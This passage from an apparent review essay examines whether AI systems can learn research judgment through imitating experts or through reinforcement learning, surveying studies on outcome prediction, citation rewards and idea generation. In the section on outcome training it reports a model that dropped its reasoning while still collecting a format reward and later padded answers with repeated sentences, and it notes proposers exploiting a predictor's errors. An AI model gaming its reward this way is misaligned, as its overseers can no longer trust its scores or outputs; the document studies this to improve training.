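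One of their examples is a project on turning tables into text after training on only a few hundred examples. The researchers began with a network that could either generate a word or copy one from the table. Their first results suggested that copying was easy to learn from so few examples, but writing fluently was not, so they kept the copying part and replaced the writing part with a pre-trained language model. They used judgment in interpreting the first results, which someone who saw only the final design would miss.

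Li and Chen explain that such steps are hard to reconstruct later because papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know their reasons, and people remember their own reasoning poorly. Some projects generate the missing steps instead. *IdeaTrail* (2026) starts from finished research and has a model write a plausible sequence of searches, notes and decisions leading up to it, while a second model checks that the steps don't give away the answer too early. A learner can pick up good working habits from such a sequence. But the sequence always leads to a success the model already knew about, whereas a researcher has to choose without knowing which route will work.

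Failures are the largest gap in the published research record. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) says that researchers pass on their failures through mentoring and conversation, while the literature records what worked. Suppose researchers try approach A 1,000 times and publish 50 successes, and try approach B 60 times and publish 30. A policy that imitates the published work will choose A in 62.5% of cases, although B is ten times as likely to succeed.

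Leaving out failures doesn't always hurt imitation. If the policy copied every attempt in this example, it would choose A 94% of the time. AlphaStar's designers used a similar filter when they ended the imitation stage by training on games that strong players had won. But a learner can't work out that B is the better choice without knowing how often each approach failed.

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, estimate the cost of losing this information. They found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent on 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of machine-learning research tasks. Papers also leave out details of successful work. A set of 23 conference papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them.

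Researchers now do much of their work in conversation with AI agents, which leaves a written record of abandoned ideas as well as finished ones. Liu and colleagues propose saving this record in a standard form. When they gave agents records of earlier failures, the agents made faster progress, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approaches. A more complete record may therefore help a learner get started but also narrow what it explores.

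### Disagreement among expert reviewers

Experts could supply judgments where outcomes are missing, but they often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as conference chairs and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports the second.

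| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | about 36% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, mostly because they agreed about many of the papers to reject. In 2014, both rejected 101 papers and both accepted only 22. To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 reviewers' scores:

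score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, personal opinion therefore accounted for half of the variation.

A system could get a reliable reward by averaging many reviewers' opinions if their errors were independent, but averaging wouldn't remove a prejudice the reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers for having many references. The committees would agree with each other and still make bad decisions.

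Seven years after the 2014 conference, reviewers' scores for accepted papers had almost no correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). For the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and the correlation among accepted papers is probably low partly because they all had fairly high scores. Still, a reward based on such reviews would probably teach a system to avoid weak work better than to recognise outstanding work.

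In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, even co-authors gave conflicting judgments of the quality of their own papers about a third of the time. A post on the blog ML@CMU concludes that the question of how good a paper is may have no objective right answer. These reviewers and authors were also judging finished papers, while research judgment requires a choice before the results exist, which is harder. Li and Chen found a related problem when they compared ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. A judge who read only the final text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs.

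### Whether research is closer to StarCraft or Go

The best argument that learning research judgment resembles learning StarCraft is that some approaches work well only after long practice. A researcher who tries an unfamiliar method, like an AlphaStar agent building its first aircraft, will often get worse results at first than with the usual one. A learner that relies on early results will abandon the method, and when each trial takes hundreds of GPU-hours, it is unlikely to return to it by chance. Published papers contain many examples of unusual approaches that eventually succeeded. By this argument, a system should start from those examples and, like AlphaStar, keep using them during RL.

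However, AlphaStar had much better material for both imitation and RL. A system learning research judgment would start from incomplete demonstrations and have fewer, less reliable outcomes to correct its copied mistakes. When trials take more resources, starting from human demonstrations becomes more necessary, but the mistakes copied from them also become harder to remove. The HOL Light results show that a learner that fails without human examples may only need a better way to explore.

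The argument for likening research judgment to Go is that a computer can judge some research without human opinion. A system can then make millions of attempts, improve on whatever it first copied, and perhaps do without human examples altogether. Geometry provers have already largely done this. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and He (2024) built a prover that generated its own training examples, so it didn't need human proofs. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) argues that AI is held back partly because human researchers can explore only a limited range of training algorithms, and that automated search can cover more of them.

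The weakness of this argument is that it assumes someone has already chosen the problem and the score. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether of a trivial lemma or an important theorem, so a system can become very good at proving statements without learning which ones are worth proving. Training on the results of small experiments may likewise teach a system to find ideas that do well in small experiments, whether or not they work in larger ones.

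This problem is more serious when the proxy score predicts an idea's real value poorly. Suppose both are normally distributed across ideas, with a correlation of 0.3. If a system picks the idea with the best proxy score out of 1,000, that idea's real value will be, on average, about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. The system would do slightly better, at 1.03, by following just four ideas to their real outcomes and keeping the best. With a correlation of 0.8, picking by proxy score from 1,000 ideas would give 2.59, and the system would need more than 100 real outcomes to match that.

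RL could also lower the correlation over time, because it reinforces anything that raises the proxy score. For example, Si and colleagues gave zero reward to ideas whose code failed, which encourages a model to propose ideas that are easy to program. They did not test whether the ideas that scored best in their small experiments would also help larger models or work on other datasets.

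## Experiments that train models to judge research

Language models can learn to predict which of two research ideas will perform better, and in one small test a trained model did this more accurately than experts. In one experiment on proposing ideas, RL improved the average idea but not the best one, while a later experiment improved both. All of these models had first learned from human text, so the experiments show how much a model can learn afterwards from expert choices, community responses and measured results.

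### Predicting measured results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, along with the benchmark results that showed which idea won. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the winner from descriptions that left out the results. This was supervised fine-tuning, but the labels came from benchmark results rather than people's opinions.

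The finished system could also search for older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs of ideas, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning. A prediction counted as correct only if the system picked the same winner when the two ideas were presented in reverse order.

Wen and colleagues then recruited 25 researchers, five per topic, to judge 45 of the pairs. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic did better than the majority, with 27 right in total, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs. Each judgment took the researchers about nine minutes, much less than they would devote to choosing a project of their own. A model that perfectly imitated their majority vote would still have been right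 only about half the time, so quick expert opinions would have been poor demonstrations for this task.

The hardest test used unpublished ideas, some from researchers and some from an AI system. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system being tested correctly predicted whether the idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system does better than chance. The lower score may also reflect the training data, since published papers leave out most of the promising ideas that failed.

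In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on which direction to take in a task, using the outcomes of AI agents' attempts to determine the answers. Some questions came from two attempts at the same task that split at some point, with only one succeeding. Others came from single attempts in which the agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another. Of the 502 questions, 112 came from machine-learning research and the rest from software engineering. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% across the two fields, compared with 25% for guessing. The models averaged 62.3% when the information needed to choose was already visible, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after more work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

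Pan and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the reasoning of a teacher model that knew which direction had turned out better. The student made better choices on unseen tasks and completed more held-out software tasks. Such demonstrations can be better than any expert's choice at the time, because the teacher already knows the result.

### Outcome training with and without imitation

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) ran the closest thing to a two-starts test on research judgment in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reason about each pair and name the winner. During RL, the model gained 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, and the answer's format could add or subtract up to 1 point.

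One version was trained with RL from the start. Another was first trained to imitate explanations of why one method had beaten another. A language model had extracted these explanations from the papers that reported the results. A third was first trained to imitate explanations by GPT-5 that had led to correct answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs each version judged correctly in both orders of the two ideas, so random guessing would score about 25%.

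| Training | Main test (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Wen and colleagues' data (1,750 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| RL only | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Explanations from papers, then RL | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5's explanations, then RL | 68.9 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the winners, without reasoning | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |

Imitating the papers' explanations made no clear difference to accuracy. The version that skipped imitation did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. With a different RL algorithm, the version that had imitated the papers scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' data, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the model RL started from. Imitating GPT-5 lowered accuracy on all three tests.

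Imitation did affect the reasoning. The version trained only with RL stopped giving reasons partway through training and still received the format reward. When Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. The versions that had imitated explanations kept writing coherent ones under the same RL algorithm. DeepSeek gave R1 a cold start for a similar reason.

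This experiment has only some of the features needed to test research judgment. Only 170 pairs had explanations from papers, and the people who wrote them already knew the results, so their explanations don't show how a researcher chooses beforehand. Exploration is also much easier when a model judges ideas than when it proposes them. A model choosing between two ideas will guess correctly half the time, so it earns reward from the start, as a beginner at Go does, but a model that has to propose an idea may never think of the good one.

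None of the other experiments described here applies the same outcome training to a proposer with and without first training it to imitate experts, and no published study appears to have done so.

### Citations as a reward

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge papers, using citations as the measure of the scientific community's response. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and publication date, and used RL to reward the model for picking the more-cited paper from titles and abstracts alone. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7% on held-out pairs and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from the following year. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the held-out pairs without special training.

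A smaller version of the judge then supplied the reward for training models to propose research ideas. For each of 4,000 highly cited papers, the model being trained suggested a group of follow-up projects. The judge compared every pair in the group, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. A panel of three language models preferred the larger model's ideas after training to its ideas before training in 81.5% of cases.

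Most of that gain didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a judge that had not learned from citations, the trained proposer's ideas still beat those of its untrained version in 73.0% of comparisons. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the test shows only that other language models rated the trained proposer's ideas as likely to have more impact.

Whether citations count as an outcome depends on what the system is meant to achieve. They accumulate after publication, and some show that another researcher used the work, so they partly measure influence on a field. For a system meant to find methods that work or claims that are true, citations are mostly evidence of what other researchers noticed and approved of. For example, a flawed benchmark can collect hundreds of citations, and a sound negative result may collect very few.

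Tong and colleagues found that the citation-trained judge could also predict reviewers' scores with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the untrained model, and online attention with 86.3%, compared with 78.1%. This suggests that the judge learned what makes a paper appeal to people. It could also have learned to recognise good work, since good work tends to earn both citations and favourable reviews. Author fame doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the judge improved even on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist. A test that separates quality from appeal would need pairs in which the less cited idea had produced the better measured result.

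The proposer's reward is closer to opinion because it is a prediction of how researchers will respond to an idea that nobody has tried. Silver and Sutton would call this prejudgement, even though the judge learned from past events.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, judged research proposals by what the community later chose to study. They had a language model turn 2,823 papers from 2024 into research proposals, with reasoning about gaps in earlier work, and trained models to imitate them. Another language model then scored each new proposal by its similarity to the closest match among papers from 2025. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score rose from 63.0 to 69.7. When researchers compared its proposals with ones reconstructed from real papers, they preferred the model's proposal 25 times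 and the reconstructed one 25 times, and called 10 pairs equal. A coding agent carried out two of the model's proposals, and both improved on their baselines, but two cases are too few to show how often such proposals succeed.

This score can't reward a good idea that no one pursued. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, offer some evidence about how often current models have such ideas. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work that researchers later did. The models reached only about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But that conclusion relies on experts' judgments of unfamiliar, untested ideas, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study were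 poor at predicting results.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations combine the choices of many people, but individual researchers often disagree. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested how often models and people agree with a paper's own authors about what to do next, without training a model. Its 80 questions, built from 19 recent machine-learning papers, each paired a next step that the paper's authors had recommended with a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Eight language models were shown each question in both answer orders, and they chose the authors' direction both times on between 45.0% and 67.5% of questions. In a pilot with ten people, each of whom saw a question in only one order, 58 of 95 choices (61.1%) matched the authors'.

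People often choose differently from the authors. Trehan and Chopra don't count these differences as mistakes, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. A model trained to imitate the authors would learn their preferences, which may or may not lead to the most productive next step.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly targets individual preferences. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas. For each rater, the team trained a reward model on that rater's ratings, then used RL to train Qwen3-8B to propose ideas that the reward model scored highly. To keep polished wording from earning reward, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before scoring.

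The reward models trained on each of the two PhD researchers' ratings ranked pairs of ideas the same way as that researcher 77% and 80% of the time. Each model agreed with the other PhD researcher about 75% of the time. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings agreed with the two researchers only 54% and 46% of the time, so a language model's ratings would have been a poor replacement for theirs.

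In the final test, the two researchers preferred their own system's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Random choices would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also far behind the best models by late 2026.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons, mainly in quantum research. Their system first scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality. It then predicts a preference from

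preference for A over B = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments from conditional rules

where the sum runs over the criteria. Suppose A scores 2 points higher than B on novelty and 1 point lower on generality. A researcher who weights the two equally prefers A by 1 point. One who gives novelty a weight of 0.3 and generality a weight of 1 prefers B by 0.4.

The system sets the initial weights from a general pattern it learns from many proposals, then adjusts them using each researcher's comparisons. Only during training does it use later evidence. A teacher model receives information about what happened after a proposal, identifies why a student model misjudged it, and revises the student's written scoring guide, rules and notes. A separate check rejects any revision that reveals the outcome. The language model's own weights never change.

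Fan and colleagues found that the method could learn opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals. In an interactive trial, its personalised rankings surfaced proposals that users were more likely to inspect, refine or pursue. But like *TIGER*, the study tests whether a system can please a particular researcher. If that researcher overlooks a promising approach, a system that accurately learns their preferences will overlook it too. Developers who add an imitation stage also have to choose whose taste to copy, and pooling several experts' choices could produce a set of preferences that none of them holds.

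### Learning from experiments that a computer runs

Si and colleagues calculated rewards without human judgment by running each proposed change to their two training programs. For the first program, the reward was accuracy on a maths test. For the second, it was 1 divided by the prediction error of a small language model after 25 minutes of training. A change that failed to run earned zero.

Qwen3-30B was the model trained with RL. On the first task, its average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the unmodified original program scored 0.480. On the second task, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round fluctuated without a clear trend on either task.

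Meanwhile, the ideas became more alike. In the first round of the second task, 51 of 128 proposals used one of two simple changes, either replacing one standard normalisation layer with another or averaging the network's weights over training. By the last round, the number had risen to 119. The model also spent less time reasoning before it proposed an idea. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning led to complicated ideas, which failed more often.

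They also tried evolutionary search, which leaves the proposer's weights unchanged. In each round, some prompts show the model earlier ideas that beat the original program and ask for variations. Others show a random selection of earlier ideas and ask for something completely different. The search begins with an equal split and gradually shifts towards variations. These are its best results after ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas:

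| Task | Original program | Evolutionary search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Minutes to train the small language model (lower is better) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human result on the first task came from a student in a graduate course, and the human result on the second came from a public competition. With GPT-5, search also found better ideas than asking for the same number of ideas without feedback. Only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early. Sonnet got its best result on the maths task in the second round, by simplifying the learning rule and then tuning its settings.

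The search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so we can't conclude that search is better than RL. Yang's *Continually Self-Improving AI* reports the same experiment, so it is not independent support.

### Why the best ideas didn't improve

The failure could have come from the starting model's training on human data, the RL objective or the program that carried out the ideas. The reward figures suggest it came mainly from a combination of the last two. On the second task, an idea that ran and only matched the original program received a reward of 0.307, while the best idea from the evolutionary search would have received 0.318. Getting an idea to run therefore added almost 30 times as much reward as improving it from the original program's level to that of the search's best idea.

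Failed runs can hide which working ideas are best. Suppose that 63% of the ideas in a group ran and matched the original, and the rest failed, which would give the average reward of 0.194 that Si and colleagues measured at the start. GRPO's formula would give each ordinary working idea a score of about 0.77 and a record-breaking one 0.84, so RL would reinforce them almost equally. If all 128 ideas ran and only one broke the record, it would score 11.3 and the others about −0.09. Failed runs also affect the average reward, which would rise to 0.246 if 80% of the ideas ran instead of 63%, even if none of the ideas got better.

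Whether an idea ran also depended on which model wrote the code. On the maths task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas worked 42% of the time when GPT-5 implemented them, half as often as when Sonnet did. A reward that penalises failed runs therefore teaches the model proposing ideas to avoid those that the coding model is bad at implementing.

The proposer's starting point probably influenced which simple ideas it favoured after RL, since the top two already made up 40% of its proposals before RL. But the experiment included no differently trained proposer for comparison, so the narrow set of initial ideas could come from this particular model rather than from human text in general.

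Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the maths task. They put earlier results in the prompt, rewarded longer reasoning, and penalised ideas that resembled those of the previous round. The penalty kept the ideas varied, but the reward rose no faster than before. All three left the reward for failed runs at zero, and the team stopped the trials early.

A later experiment changed both the reward and the exploration. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose improvements to the training of other language models. They calculated that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical RL run could take 1.15 million GPU-hours, so they had a frozen language model read the results of 100 real experiments and predict how much each proposal would help. The reward was the predicted improvement over the original program, scaled partly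 by how much results vary by chance. It included a bonus for approaches that few other proposals in the group used.

A proposer can learn to exploit a predictor's mistakes, so Lin and colleagues kept running some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the real results to the predictor's examples. When they left the examples fixed, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. The same could happen to the judges trained by Wen and colleagues or Tong and colleagues if they supplied rewards for a long RL run.

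On unseen tasks, each trained model proposed four ideas at a time, and the team ran them. The table shows the improvement over the original program for standard language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Negative numbers mean the ideas made the program worse.

| Proposer | Average idea | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 11.4 |
| After imitating 300 selected proposals | −12.2 | 5.5 |
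| After imitating only the proposals that had worked | −23.0 | 9.7 |
| After RL with predicted improvements | 17.1 | 23.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 real results | 6.2 | 11.3 |

RL raised both the average score and the best-of-four score. Qwen3.8-27B had also learned from human text before RL, so starting from human text doesn't by itself prevent RL from finding better ideas. Training the model to imitate the selected proposals made it worse, even when all of those proposals had worked. Lin and colleagues didn't continue either imitation run with RL, so we can't tell whether RL would have undone the damage.

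The best of four is also a much easier measure to improve than the best of 128. The best of four was 19.3 points above the average before training and 6.3 points above it afterwards. RL may have mostly removed bad ideas, and the untrained model might catch up with the trained one if both could make hundreds of attempts. Lin and colleagues also used a newer model and different tasks than Si and colleagues did, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which change mattered most.

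### An experiment with two starts

The missing experiment would train two copies of the same proposer with the same outcome reward, after training only one of them to imitate experts. The demonstrations should record what researchers knew, what they decided to try next and what they rejected, all before they saw the results. They should also include failed projects. Researchers' saved conversations with AI agents could supply much of this.

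Four versions of the proposer would separate the main explanations:

| Version | Before RL | During RL |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | no further training | outcome reward |
| Expert start | imitates researchers' choices | outcome reward |
| Expert start with penalty | imitates researchers' choices | outcome reward and a KL penalty for moving away from the imitator |
| Format control | imitates the starting model's own proposals that ran | outcome reward |

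The third version is included because AlphaStar gained far more from RL when its penalty stayed in place. The fourth would test whether experts' choices teach the model anything beyond how to write a proposal that runs. All four would start from the same pre-trained model, so the experiment would measure the effect of expert demonstrations rather than that of human text as a whole.

Every version should get the same number of real experiments. With 10,000 ideas per run at 3.3 GPU-hours each, as in Si and colleagues' second task, three runs of each version would take about 400,000 GPU-hours, close to what the campaign in *MLE Agents* used. The experimenters should report the cost of collecting the demonstrations separately, and publish results throughout training in case one version overtakes another. They should also repair failed code before scoring an idea, or leave the idea out, so that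 the reward doesn't mainly measure how easy the idea is to program.

For the main test, each trained model would propose 256 ideas for each of ten tasks it had never seen, which would add about 100,000 GPU-hours. The experimenters would report the average result and the best of 1, 16 and 256 ideas. They would need to run the apparent winners again, because even if all 256 ideas were equally good, the best result would be about 2.8 standard deviations above average by chance. They should also test the winners on larger networks and other datasets.

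A second test would use outcomes that did not yet exist during training. The models would rank projects that researchers had just begun, and the experimenters would seal the rankings for two years. They would then check every project, whether abandoned or published, for results that other groups could reproduce and use, and would measure citations separately.

If the expert start led early and the direct version later matched it, demonstrations would have saved time without changing the final result. If the expert start had the better average but the direct version found better ideas in 256 attempts, that would be good evidence that demonstrations cap the quality of the best ideas, which matters most for discovery. If the format control did as well as the expert start, the benefit would have come from learning to write workable proposals, and the experts' judgment would have added little.
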